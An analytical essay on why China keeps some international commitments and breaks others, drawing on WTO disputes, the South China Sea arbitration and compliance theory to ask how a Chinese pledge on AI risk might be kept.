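# When China keeps or breaks international commitments, and what that implies for an AI risk pledge

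## What counts as keeping a commitment, and how scholars explain the pattern

The People's Republic of China took its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and has since joined treaties on trade, arms control, the environment and human rights. It has kept these commitments unevenly. When China loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), it usually changes the law or rule at issue. In 2016, an international tribunal ruled against China's maritime claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing rejected the ruling. Some factories in eastern China kept making CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, years after the government had banned it.

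Scholars call it selective compliance when a state keeps some commitments and not others, in a pattern that can be explained. An artificial intelligence (AI) risk pledge is a government's promise to limit, test, disclose or keep human control over dangerous AI systems or uses. Such pledges are too new to have much of a record, so a forecast of whether China would keep one has to rely on how China treated older commitments in other fields, and why.

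### Commitment, compliance and depth

A commitment is a public undertaking to other states. It may be a treaty, a ruling that China agreed in advance to accept, or a statement by a leader. Compliance is conduct that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason. A government complies with a promised emissions cap even if it stays under the cap only because a recession has closed its steel mills. Depth is how much a commitment requires a state to change what it would otherwise have done, so a promise to continue existing policies has almost none.

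States can also comply with an agreement that fails to achieve its goal. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

"Keeping a commitment" can mean many things. Suppose China promises that every company on its territory will test its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release and send the results to a body the signatories share. At least five outcomes are possible.

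| Outcome | What happens | Under the invented pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Law and practice both match the commitment | Every company tests first and sends in its results |
| Paper compliance | Beijing changes the law or rule as required, while the practice complained of continues | A ministry orders the tests, then accepts forms with no results in them |
| Reinterpretation of the text | Beijing reads the commitment so that its conduct fits | Officials hold that "release" means sale to the public, which leaves out models supplied to the army |
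| Evasion by firms or localities | Beijing wants compliance, but those who must comply do not | Two companies skip the tests, and a city government with shares in one of them looks away |
| Open refusal | Beijing declares that it will not carry out the commitment | The government announces that no results will go abroad |

Paper compliance and evasion can look the same from outside, since in both a rule exists and conduct does not follow it. They differ in whether Beijing is trying to enforce the rule, which is often hard to establish. The difference matters because technical help or more inspectors might stop evasion but would do nothing for a rule that its makers never meant to enforce.

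Suppose the ministry has issued its order, and ten of twelve companies test and report. The other two supply untested models to business customers and argue that this is not "release". Has China kept its pledge?

Suppose China signs an AI pledge covering every company and passes the rules to carry it out, but two companies break them. Whether China has kept its commitment depends on the standard used. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps, even where the real target of the treaty is private conduct. Under the pledge's wording, China has fallen short, because every company was covered. Chayes and Chayes also offer a looser test, which aims to keep deviation within acceptable bounds. They compare it to a speed limit, where American police tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over. By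 that test, most signatories would tolerate violations by two minor firms, but the pledge would have failed in its purpose if those firms had the two most capable models in the country.

The argument over "release" would remain. Mao (2019), in *China and International Normative Order*, found that China broadly accepts international norms in principle but disputes whether they apply to the case at hand, which it can do because negotiators leave norms ambiguous. Ku argues in *The Rise of China* that appeals to compliance will not settle disputes between Beijing and Washington, because the law gives some support both to Beijing's position, international law "with the U.N. at its core", and to Washington's, a "rules-based order". The United States has also read rules creatively. Chayes and Chayes recount that when world trade rules barred import quotas, lawyers for the Nixon administration devised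 an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States.

### How much a good record proves

For decades after 1945, scholars paid little attention to compliance. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) attributes this to the dominance of realism, which explains what states do by power and interest and gives treaties little role. The scholars who revived the subject in the 1990s disagreed about how to interpret a record of kept promises.

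Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply. Governments cannot keep recalculating whether each rule still serves their interests, officials follow rules by habit, and negotiators have usually shaped a treaty to suit their country. They argue that few apparent breaches are deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the staff, money or expertise to control private conduct, or the change may take years, so judging compliance at a single moment can mislead. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report how much they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help. Chayes and Chayes therefore favor assistance and clarification over punishment.

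Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes cheat, but regard such cases as rare. In one case, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

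Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this proves much. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears few wrong notes in either place. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realizing that her own orchestras have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that states promise what they would have done anyway.

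In a simple model of a trade agreement, two states each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and can agree to cut them by the same amount. Both gain from the deal, but either would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Only the threat that the other side will return to high tariffs for a time deters cheating, and it works only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from cheating. With a 5 per cent cut, two periods of punishment are enough. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent. The limit exists because states discount the future. States in the model value a loss one period away at 95 per cent of the same loss today, so even permanent punishment amounts to only nineteen times the loss from a single period.

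The historical evidence is only suggestive. Downs and colleagues point out that SALT II, a 1979 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear missiles, let each side's total weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. (A treaty that is shallow for countries that have already made cuts can be deep for a latecomer whose industry is still growing, so depth has to be judged country by country.) By contrast, the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these agreements count as deep, but suggest that the depth may be illusory because the Soviet system that supplied the baseline no longer exists. That reply is weak for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which came four years before the Soviet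 Union ended.

Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. These were expensive and reduced the cargo a tanker could hold, but compliance became almost perfect. The Chayes school credits transparency, since an inspector can see a tank but can rarely catch a discharge. Downs and colleagues answer that port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are hard to separate, and a rule-maker would want both equipment that inspectors can see and the power to detain ships that lack it.

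Chayes and Chayes and Downs and colleagues disagree less than they first seem to. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and Downs and colleagues say that the figure would be misleading even if someone could. For someone judging a Chinese pledge, a long record of kept promises is weak evidence about a new one that asks much more of China, and a breach is weak evidence of bad faith until someone has ruled out vague wording and incapacity. A commitment's depth is hard to measure in practice because that means estimating what China would have done without it. Downs and colleagues use conduct at the time of signing, or the trend before it, and call both estimates crude. In AI, either baseline would soon be out of date, because companies' practices can change within months. If ten of the twelve companies in the invented pledge were already testing their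 models, their reports would be almost no evidence of whether Beijing can be held to a promise it finds burdensome.

### From one order to several

Research on China long focused on whether the country accepted the international system or wanted to overturn it, rather than on whether it kept its commitments. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, Johnston (2003) examined a set of indicators of Chinese foreign policy and found that in some cases they pointed towards acceptance of the status quo, contrary to a growing number of sceptics. By then, other scholars were studying compliance directly. Ann Kent had traced the limits of China's compliance in its dealings with the UN human rights bodies, and comparisons across trade, arms control, the environment and human rights followed in the 2000s. China's record differed across these fields, so a single label described the country poorly.

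Johnston's *China in a World of Orders* (2019) concludes that asking whether China supports or challenges the US-led "liberal international order" is the wrong question, because it presumes there is only one order. Johnston counts at least eight, each with its own rules and institutions for a particular issue, and finds that China supports some, rejects others and tolerates the rest. *Failure of Engagement* (2021) lists them as territory, arms control, trade, finance, information, the environment, political rights and social rights. The rules in one field can contradict those in another, and the article adds that many countries besides China comply more in some fields than in others.

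In Mao's three cases, China complied fully with the climate norm of "common but differentiated responsibilities", partly with UN sanctions on North Korea, and, in the South China Sea dispute, not at all with the norm of taking disputes to international judges. The climate norm requires less of developing countries, and China counts itself as one. China therefore complied most fully with the norm that required the least of it, as Downs and colleagues would have expected.

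A Brookings paper (2022) instead describes one overarching strategy, more than a decade old, to loosen the liberal powers' hold on the institutions of the global order. That may well be right, but it doesn't predict which promises China will keep. A state with that aim could obey trade rulings because it profits from open markets, and reject a maritime award because it wants control of the sea. Johnston's account describes differences between established fields but gives no rule for placing a new one, and AI touches at least three of the eight (arms control, trade and information). Placing an AI pledge therefore requires knowing why China's behavior differs between fields.

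### Six explanations, as questions

Scholars have offered six main reasons why China keeps some international commitments and breaks others, and each suggests a question to ask about an AI risk pledge. They cover the commitment's subject and legal form, then power and reputation abroad, and finally politics and administration at home.

1. Does the commitment touch a core interest? Beijing is least likely to honour a commitment that cuts into the matters it officially declares it will not bargain over, such as party rule, sovereignty and territorial integrity, and The National Interest's *How China Sees World Order* finds it especially likely to reject prevailing rules on security issues near its borders.
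2. Is it binding law or a political statement, and who rules on a breach? Precise legal duties with an outside judge leave less room for reinterpretation than a political statement, which is a pledge that states do not intend to be legally binding.
3. Will the balance of power shift while the commitment lasts? A promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later be strong enough to gain by breaking it (theorists call this a commitment problem), and Fravel (2025), in *China*, observes that Beijing has pressed its own vision of order harder as its capabilities have grown.
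4. What would a breach cost China abroad? A state that breaks its word may find that others trust it less afterwards, and Downs and Jones describe this reputational cost as the linchpin of the leading theory of how states cooperate without central enforcement.
5. Does keeping it help or hurt the leadership at home? Leaders keep promises that strengthen their position, and may pay an audience cost, meaning disapproval at home, if they go back on a public threat or promise.
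6. Can Beijing make firms and local governments comply? Where a commitment depends on the conduct of companies and officials far from the capital, it can fail even though the leadership wants it kept.

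## Does the commitment touch a core interest?

Chinese officials began using "core interest" in diplomacy in January 2003, when Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan applied the phrase to Taiwan in a meeting with US Secretary of State Colin Powell. In *China's Assertive Behavior*, Swaine traced the phrase's spread through official sources. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, mentioned China's core interests in a foreign-policy context in one article in 2001 and 325 articles in 2010.

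The phrase "core interest" matters for forecasting because Chinese officials say they will not bargain over core interests. Swaine quotes them as promising to "never waver, compromise, or yield" on such matters. *Securing China's core interests* (Zeng, Xiao and Breslin, 2015) quotes Xi Jinping saying in 2013 that no country should expect China to trade its core interests away. It also quotes the scholar Shi Yinhong saying that China should compromise only over interests that are not core. If officials mean this, China will bargain over peripheral interests but refuse, or later abandon, commitments that cut into core ones.

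### The official lists

Dai Bingguo, then the senior official in charge of foreign policy, gave the first authoritative list in July 2009, at talks with the United States. Campbell, Meick and colleagues (2013), in *China's "Core Interests" and the East China Sea*, report that he ranked three items:

1. China's basic systems and national security
2. sovereignty and territorial integrity
3. sustained economic and social development

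In a December 2010 article on the foreign ministry's website, Dai wrote that the first item, the political system, meant "the CPC leadership", or rule by the Communist Party (quoted in Beijing Review, 2013). A government white paper of September 2011 listed six core interests: state sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the political system together with social stability, and the "basic safeguards" for sustainable development.

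Later statements have mostly changed the emphasis. In November 2024 Xi told President Biden that China had four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. A May 2025 white paper on national security links Taiwan, the South China Sea and maritime rights more directly than its 2019 predecessor did, according to The Diplomat (2025).

China's legal record broadly fits the prediction. In *China and Sovereignty in International Law*, deLisle (2024) finds that Beijing is most flexible about its sovereignty in economic law, firmer on human rights, and firmest on territory. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted obligations on subsidies, patents and foreign service companies that required large changes to its domestic law. It also accepted some terms stricter than those for other members.

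But every version of the list includes economic development. Read literally, that makes trade a core interest, yet China accepted foreign rules on trade when it joined the WTO, probably because joining helped it develop. So we need to know both whether a commitment touches a core interest and whether keeping it would help or harm that interest.

### Foot and Walter's more exact version

Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter build that distinction into their theory in *Global norms and major state behaviour* (2013). They start from "domestic salience", meaning how directly a global norm and its rules affect the way a country organizes its social and political life. (A related idea, centrality, concerns only the party's hold on power.) They argue that salience determines which of three influences matters most.

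When salience is high, behavior depends mainly on how well the global norm fits the dominant domestic norms. When salience is low, governments have more freedom to choose, and two other influences matter more. One is whether leaders see the rules as legitimate, both in how states made them and in how the rules divide burdens and benefits. The other is how leaders expect compliance to affect the ranking of states by power.

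Foot and Walter would expect China to comply poorly with an invented rule requiring governments to let citizens read any foreign website, however fairly states had drafted it. Such a rule would reach deep into Chinese political life and clash with the party's control of information. A second invented rule, setting how much capital banks must hold, would affect daily life much less. China's response would depend more on whether it had a say in the rule and on whether its banks or America's would bear the cost.

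Foot and Walter tested the theory on China and the United States in five areas: the limited use of force, international review of economic policy, nuclear non-proliferation, climate protection and financial regulation. The *Conclusion* (2010) to their book describes "a very mixed picture for both countries". The political scientist Daniel Drezner summarizes the trends in an exchange about the book, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2012). China's consistency with global norms was generally low under Mao, and after his death it rose in four of the five areas. The United States had been more selective, although it had promoted many of the norms itself.

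Bank regulation is the clearest case of that contrast. Foot and Walter write that quarrels among American interests delayed the Basel II agreement on bank capital and then kept the United States from implementing it after 2004. By comparison, China appears to have applied the Basel standards to its major banks fairly effectively in the same decade.

The exception to China's upward trend was the review of economic policy by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Beijing seemed comfortable with it for decades, but by the mid-2000s IMF pressure over the exchange rate clashed with the leadership's priorities of domestic growth and stability. China also complained that the rules demanded too little of rich countries, above all the United States. Poor fit with domestic priorities and perceived unfairness would both have discouraged compliance, so we cannot tell from this case which one was responsible.

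Miles Kahler, another reviewer in the Xia and colleagues exchange, objects that leaving out human rights and democratization skews the results in China's favor. Foot and Walter reply that the omission does not bias their conclusions much. They point out that China has joined UN peace operations with human rights mandates and signed the core human rights treaties, and that the United States is selective about human rights too.

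Kahler's argument is stronger. Signing is a weak measure, since China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has not ratified it. Human rights is the field where salience is highest and fit is worst, so it would have been the sharpest test of Foot and Walter's theory. Leaving it out inflates China's average but does not damage the theory, which would have predicted a poor record on human rights.

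### The South China Sea award

China's best-known refusal to keep a commitment involves the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which it ratified in 1996. The convention gives a coastal state a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and an exclusive economic zone of up to 200, in which it alone controls fishing and drilling. A rock that cannot support human habitation or an economic life of its own gets only the territorial sea. A reef submerged at high tide gets neither. UNCLOS members also agree in advance to compulsory arbitration and to be bound by the result.

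China claims most of the South China Sea and marks its claim on maps with a "nine-dash line" that runs close to its neighbors' coasts. In 2012 its ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground off the main Philippine island of Luzon, after a standoff. The Philippines began arbitration against China in January 2013. China refused to take part but published a paper setting out its objections. Under UNCLOS, a party's absence does not stop a case, so the five arbitrators went ahead. They issued their award, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), on July 12, 2016.

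Beijing's main objection was that the tribunal had no right to hear the case. Zhang and Liu (2026) give the standard version of this argument in *Unmasking decade-long farce of so-called South China Sea arbitration case*, an article from the state news agency Xinhua. They say the case was about both land ownership, which UNCLOS does not govern, and sea boundary disputes, which China had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006 through an opt-out in the convention.

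The tribunal avoided both problems. It decided what maritime zones the islands could generate for any owner, without deciding who owned them. It found that Scarborough Shoal and the rocks of the Spratly Islands, a scattered group west of the Philippines, generate zones of no more than 12 miles each. China therefore had no economic zone that could overlap with the Philippine one, so there was no boundary to draw. Under UNCLOS, a tribunal settles disputes about its own jurisdiction, so the convention gave China no right to overrule it on this point.

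Zhang and Liu also dispute the award's reasoning. The tribunal classed even Taiping, the largest of the Spratlys at about half a square kilometre, as a rock, a standard they argue would void many other countries' claims. Their argument has some merit, since Japan and the United States both claim wide zones around tiny islands. But members of UNCLOS agreed to accept awards even when they think the awards are wrong.

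Three years after the ruling, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, checked whether China was complying. In *Failing or Incomplete*, it divided the ruling into eleven parts and found China in compliance with two.

| What the tribunal found | China's conduct by 2019 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| China has no historic rights inside the nine-dash line beyond its UNCLOS zones | It reasserted historic rights the day after the award | No |
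| Scarborough Shoal and the Spratlys generate no economic zones | It left its claim vague | Unclear |
| Second Thomas Shoal lies in the Philippine economic zone | Its coast guard patrolled there, and a navy helicopter harassed a supply mission | No |
| China occupied Mischief Reef unlawfully | It kept a naval and air base there | No |
| China unlawfully blocked Philippine exploration for oil and gas at Reed Bank | It went on blocking it | No |
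| China's 2012 fishing ban violated Philippine rights | It declared a ban every summer | No |
| China failed to stop its own boats fishing in Philippine waters | Hundreds of boats operated under coast guard supervision | No |
| China unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen from Scarborough Shoal | It let them fish outside the reef, but not in the lagoon | Yes |
| China tolerated the harvesting of endangered species | Clam harvesting fell after 2016, then resumed | No |
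| China's island-building damaged the reefs | It finished building in the Spratlys by late 2016 | Yes |
| Chinese ships created a risk of collision | They made similar maneuvers elsewhere | No |

China's compliance with these two findings is weak evidence that the award changed what it did, because China was going to do both things anyway. AMTI attributes the end of island-building to a lack of space for new landfill, and the access at Scarborough to an apparent gesture of goodwill towards Rodrigo Duterte, the new Philippine president, who had played down the award.

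Rating China as compliant on fishing is now hard to defend. The Chinese Consulate General in Cebu (2026) says Philippine official ships and "so-called fishing vessels" have intruded at Scarborough Shoal since the second half of 2023, forcing China to take "necessary measures". Xinhua's *China calls on US to stop sowing discord, creating trouble, instigating antagonism* (2025) reports that China protested after the United States backed the Philippines in rejecting a Chinese plan for a national nature reserve at the shoal. In January 2026, China said it had warned a Philippine government aircraft away from the shoal.

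Beijing has not softened its language either. On the award's tenth anniversary in July 2026, China's ambassador in Manila called it "thoroughly illegal" (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*). The embassy called it "waste paper", while 13 allies of the Philippines rejected China's claims (Oliquino, 2026, *13 Phl allies reject China's sea claims*). Yet China has not left UNCLOS. Beijing accuses Manila of violating the same convention, according to *Selective application* (2026), an article from the Philippine news site Inquirer.net.

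The official lists of core interests include territorial integrity, which could explain the refusal. But under Foot and Walter's definition, salience is low, because fishing zones hundreds of kilometres from the mainland barely affect how China organizes its domestic life. China's objections to the tribunal's legitimacy and its rivalry with the United States would then explain the refusal. The two accounts differ on whether China would accept a tribunal it had helped to choose. China has never put a territorial dispute before any kind of international court, which favors the territorial explanation.

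China has been more willing to negotiate than its rhetoric suggests. In November 2018 it signed a memorandum with the Philippines that could have led to joint oil and gas development at Reed Bank. AMTI judged that a Chinese investment there under Philippine supervision would have been consistent with the award. China was firmest in refusing to let outsiders rule on the dispute.

### Do other great powers behave any better?

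The day before the award, Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Diplomat* that China would ignore it, as all great powers do. He claimed that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it believed infringed its sovereignty or national security.

His main American example was *Nicaragua v. United States*. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice over the mining of its harbors and US support for the Contra rebels. Three days earlier, Washington had given notice that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes in Central America for the next two years. The court held that this came too late, because the United States had promised six months' notice of any such change. Washington then withdrew from the case and, in October 1985, from the court's compulsory jurisdiction.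 In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed reparations. Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and paid nothing, and a friendlier Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

The United States acted much as China did in 2016. Both governments denied jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings on the merits and rejected the result. China arguably had the better excuse, because UNCLOS allowed it to opt out and it had done so more than six years before the suit. The United States also withdrew its general consent to be sued, whereas China remains a party to UNCLOS.

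Allison's rule is weaker as a generalization. One of his examples was Russia, which seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in 2013 and refused to take part when the Netherlands brought a case under UNCLOS. But in 2019 Russia paid the Dutch 2.7 million euros to settle it. By then the ship and its crew had long been free, and a small payment threatened nothing that Moscow cared about. The qualification "in its own view" also makes Allison's claim hard to disprove, because whenever a great power obeys a ruling, one can say that it did not see its security at stake.

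*Selective Legalism and China's Ordercraft* argues that Beijing would have no reason to spend a decade discrediting this ruling if rulings meant nothing to great powers. Messingschlager, who wrote the paper, thinks Beijing does so because even an unenforced verdict gives other states a common position to rally around. That may be so, but China has been willing to accept this consequence of defying the ruling.

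Allison's argument implies that China's refusal in 2016 is poor evidence that it is less law-abiding than other great powers. The refusal is still good evidence of what China will do when a binding ruling goes against it on territory. That matters more for judging a Chinese pledge, which requires predicting China's behavior rather than comparing it with other powers.

### Deciding what is core before the event

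The main weakness of this explanation is that people can easily decide what was "core" afterwards, calling a matter core if China broke its promise and peripheral if China kept it. A theory used that way can never be wrong and is useless for forecasting.

In 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese officials had privately told Americans that the South China Sea was a core interest, and the claim became widely accepted. Swaine searched official sources up to early 2011 and found no public statement calling it one. Beijing had repeatedly named only Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang as core interests. When asked about the sea, it neither confirmed nor denied the report.

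Beijing appears to value ambiguity about which issues are core interests. In April 2013 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, were "of course" a core interest. Campbell and colleagues found that the ministry changed this in its published transcript to say that the issue "touches on" core interests. They suggest that vagueness lets Beijing adjust its position without looking weak at home or provoking its neighbors.

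Chinese scholars do not agree on what counts as a core interest either. Zeng and colleagues studied 108 Chinese journal articles on core interests from 2008 to 2013. Only 23.1 per cent clearly defined the term, and only four articles (3.7 per cent) called the South China Sea islands a core interest. Government agencies have a reason to stretch the label because it may bring them money and power. People in the forestry sector, for example, have promoted a tree-planting program as a core interest.

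A forecaster can reduce the problem by coding each commitment before its outcome is known, using only party and government texts from before the day China made the commitment. These include reports to party congresses, white papers, leaders' speeches and official foreign ministry transcripts, but not articles by scholars and retired generals. The forecaster should record the exact wording, since saying that an issue "is" a core interest sends a stronger signal than saying that it "touches on" one. The forecaster should also code each clause separately, because China could accept UNCLOS as a whole and still reject its arbitration. Two people should code independently, as Zeng and colleagues did with their articles, reaching over 92 per cent agreement.

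Four grades are probably enough:

- **Named:** officials have publicly called the issue itself a core interest.
- **Covered:** they have not named it, but the clause would limit party rule, national security, sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- **Development only:** it falls under nothing on the lists except economic and social development.
- **Outside:** it falls under none of the official items.

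The theory looks weaker when this scheme is applied to past cases than it does in hindsight. Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang are "named", but China makes few promises to other states about them, so they offer little test of the theory. (Hong Kong, the subject of a 1984 treaty with Britain, is a partial exception.) The South China Sea was "covered" when the Philippines sued, and China's refusal fits the theory. But China's other territorial disputes were also "covered", and it was often willing to compromise on them. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had offered compromises in 17, mostly over land borders. Many of those compromises predate the official lists, but territorial integrity was already a stated principle of Chinese foreign policy in the 1950s.

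China's record is also mixed in the third grade, "development only", which includes both WTO membership and IMF review of the exchange rate. China accepted the first and came to resist the second, though Swaine found no official source that called the currency's value a core interest. Foot and Walter's question about fit explains the difference better than the lists do, because joining the WTO supported the leadership's plan for growth, while a faster rise in the currency threatened exporters.

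The clearest evidence against the theory would be China making real sacrifices to keep a commitment that two coders had graded "named" or "covered", or openly refusing one they had graded "outside". Evasion by firms would not count, because it is weak evidence of what the leadership wanted. The theory would have failed if, over a reasonable number of cases, China kept commitments in the upper grades at least as often as the rest.

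Grades need updating, but an updated grade should apply only to new commitments. A coder working after May 2025 could reasonably move the South China Sea closer to "named" because of that month's white paper, but could not use the paper to explain a refusal in 2016. Also in May 2025, a defence ministry spokesperson warned the Philippines against offending China's "core interest", according to Xinhua's *China warns Philippines against offending its core interest in any form* (2025). The spokesperson was answering a question that also covered possible Philippine exercises with Taiwan's troops, so a careful coder would not treat the answer as naming the sea. An AI pledge needs the same care, since a clause admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centers could be "covered" even if AI itself is not a core interest.

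## Is it binding law or a political statement, and who rules on a breach?

The Law of the Sea convention and the WTO agreements are both binding law, and both let outside judges make the final ruling on a breach. China rejected the South China Sea award but usually acts on WTO rulings, so knowing that a Chinese commitment is binding does little to help a forecaster predict whether China will comply.

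### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal character of a commitment into three properties. Obligation means that the rule legally binds the state, so other governments can judge its conduct under international law and claim legal remedies. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what the state must, may or must not do. Delegation means that states have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and sometimes make further rules.

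In the hypothetical pledge on testing AI models, obligation would depend on whether governments signed a treaty or issued a communiqué, and precision on whether the text defined "release". Delegation would depend on whether Beijing or a panel it could not overrule decided if the pledge covered a model for the army.

Each property is a matter of degree, and negotiators can raise or lower one without changing the others. Abbott and colleagues score some well-known agreements as follows.

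| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| WTO rule that governments must treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol; US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a 1992 UN plan for sustainable development | Low | High | Moderate |
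| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The scores don't measure how much a rule demands of states, and a communiqué can demand as much as a treaty. They also don't measure whether states obey the rule. Abbott and colleagues left out both on purpose, because otherwise nobody could ask whether legalization improves compliance.

A binding treaty can also require very little. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Even a precise rule may change nothing. Drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour might slow down more if told to drive slowly than if given a 55-mile-an-hour limit.

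The states bound by a vague rule decide for themselves what it means, unless a third party has the authority to interpret it, in which case the vagueness gives that third party power. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a law article that builds on this scheme, notes that very precise wording may indicate that states have delegated little, presumably because it leaves the outside body less to decide.

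### Why governments avoid binding themselves

Governments often choose weaker, informal agreements deliberately, to avoid a visible national pledge and a fight over ratification. They can reach these agreements quickly and quietly, and change or drop them later. Informal agreements can also cover major issues. Washington and Moscow settled the Cuban missile crisis informally in 1962, and Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made an informal pledge against hacking for commercial gain in 2015.

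The drawback of an informal promise is that others have less reason to believe it. International law has few means of enforcement, so the legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states weaken their promises further by choosing non-binding forms or by leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. Perhaps a government sometimes values being able to back out more than being credible.

If that is right, a simple count of broken promises would exaggerate the effect of legal form, because governments that doubt they will comply would tend to pick the informal version. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether binding form changes conduct much when no strong third party backs it. But they note that states word their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments think it does.

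### China's record at the WTO

A WTO case starts with consultations between the governments. If these fail, a panel rules on the complaint, and the loser can appeal. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions of equivalent value.

In *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, Zhou counts 47 disputes that other WTO members had brought against China by 1 October 2021. Several governments often complained about the same policy, so the 47 disputes cover 34 separate matters. Of the 27 completed matters, China had settled 15 and acted on WTO rulings in the other 12. Six more were still in litigation and one had lapsed. Over a longer period, the United States had been the defendant in 156 disputes and the European Union in 89.

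China gave up a good deal in these cases. It abolished tax rebates that favored domestic chip makers, export subsidies for goods it had designated "famous brands", and subsidies for wind-turbine makers that used local parts. It also removed export duties on raw materials, including rare earths. WTO rules let most members charge export duties, but China had promised on joining to abolish nearly all of its own, and the appeal judges held that it could not justify them on conservation grounds. China complied, although Zhou considers the rule unreasonably rigid.

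Outside disputes over anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, Zhou rates China's compliance as better than that of the system's other main users. The settlements are slightly weaker evidence of compliance than the rulings, because in two of the 15, over Brazilian sugar and Mexican complaints about textile subsidies, the governments reached a diplomatic solution and published no details of what China had changed.

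### The publications case

The most difficult ruling for Beijing concerned books, recordings and films. China promised to open up the right to import goods when it joined the WTO, but it kept a state monopoly on importing reading matter, audiovisual products, sound recordings and films for cinemas. It also restricted foreign-invested companies from distributing such goods inside China. The government had long regarded the monopoly as essential to censorship. Under the coding scheme for core interests, the case would probably have counted as "covered", because censorship protects party rule.

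The United States complained and won. Several ministries had issued the rules jointly and had to coordinate the revision, and five years passed between the first consultations and implementation. China then repealed or revised every measure at issue except two on films. Legally, importing books and recordings was no longer reserved for companies chosen by the state.

China did not open up film imports, apparently because the state companies involved resisted. Instead, it signed a memorandum with Washington that let in more American films as agreed compensation. Zhou calls the film case China's only major failure to comply among the completed cases.

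Censorship stayed as strict as before, and the ruling had not required China to relax it. Once the right to import books no longer depended on the system for censoring them, Beijing could give up the import monopoly and continue censoring. This is a partial exception to the core-interest explanation, and it suggests that a government is more likely to obey a ruling when it can do so without giving up what it cares about most.

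It is harder to establish how much changed for importers. A company must still apply to become an eligible importer, and Zhou finds it unclear whether officials apply the published criteria or use their discretion. A foreign publisher rejected without a stated reason is hardly better off than under the monopoly.

### Does practice follow the law?

In *Paper Compliance*, Webster (2013) accepts that China has a strong record and has reformed its legal system to accommodate the WTO. But he argues that it left inconsistent regulations in place after several rulings, and that its political and legal systems allow various kinds of non-compliance even after the law has changed.

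The credit card dispute is a good example of this charge. The United States won a case on electronic payment services, China revised its regulations, and Zhou counts the ruling as implemented. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) reports that in a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express but did not commit to licensing them. China also still required foreign card companies to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, in a market controlled by the state monopoly UnionPay.

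CIBEL (2017), a research center at the University of New South Wales, replied that concerns about compliance "on paper" were reasonable but probably overstated. Most of the adverse rulings China had to implement concerned trade in goods or anti-dumping and similar duties, and in the goods cases the center judged the quality and speed of compliance satisfactory. The reply relies on earlier work by Zhou, so it adds little independent support. *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?*, a blog post by a trade specialist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more useful because it reports that Cato researchers did their own study and also found that China did a reasonably good job of complying with rulings.

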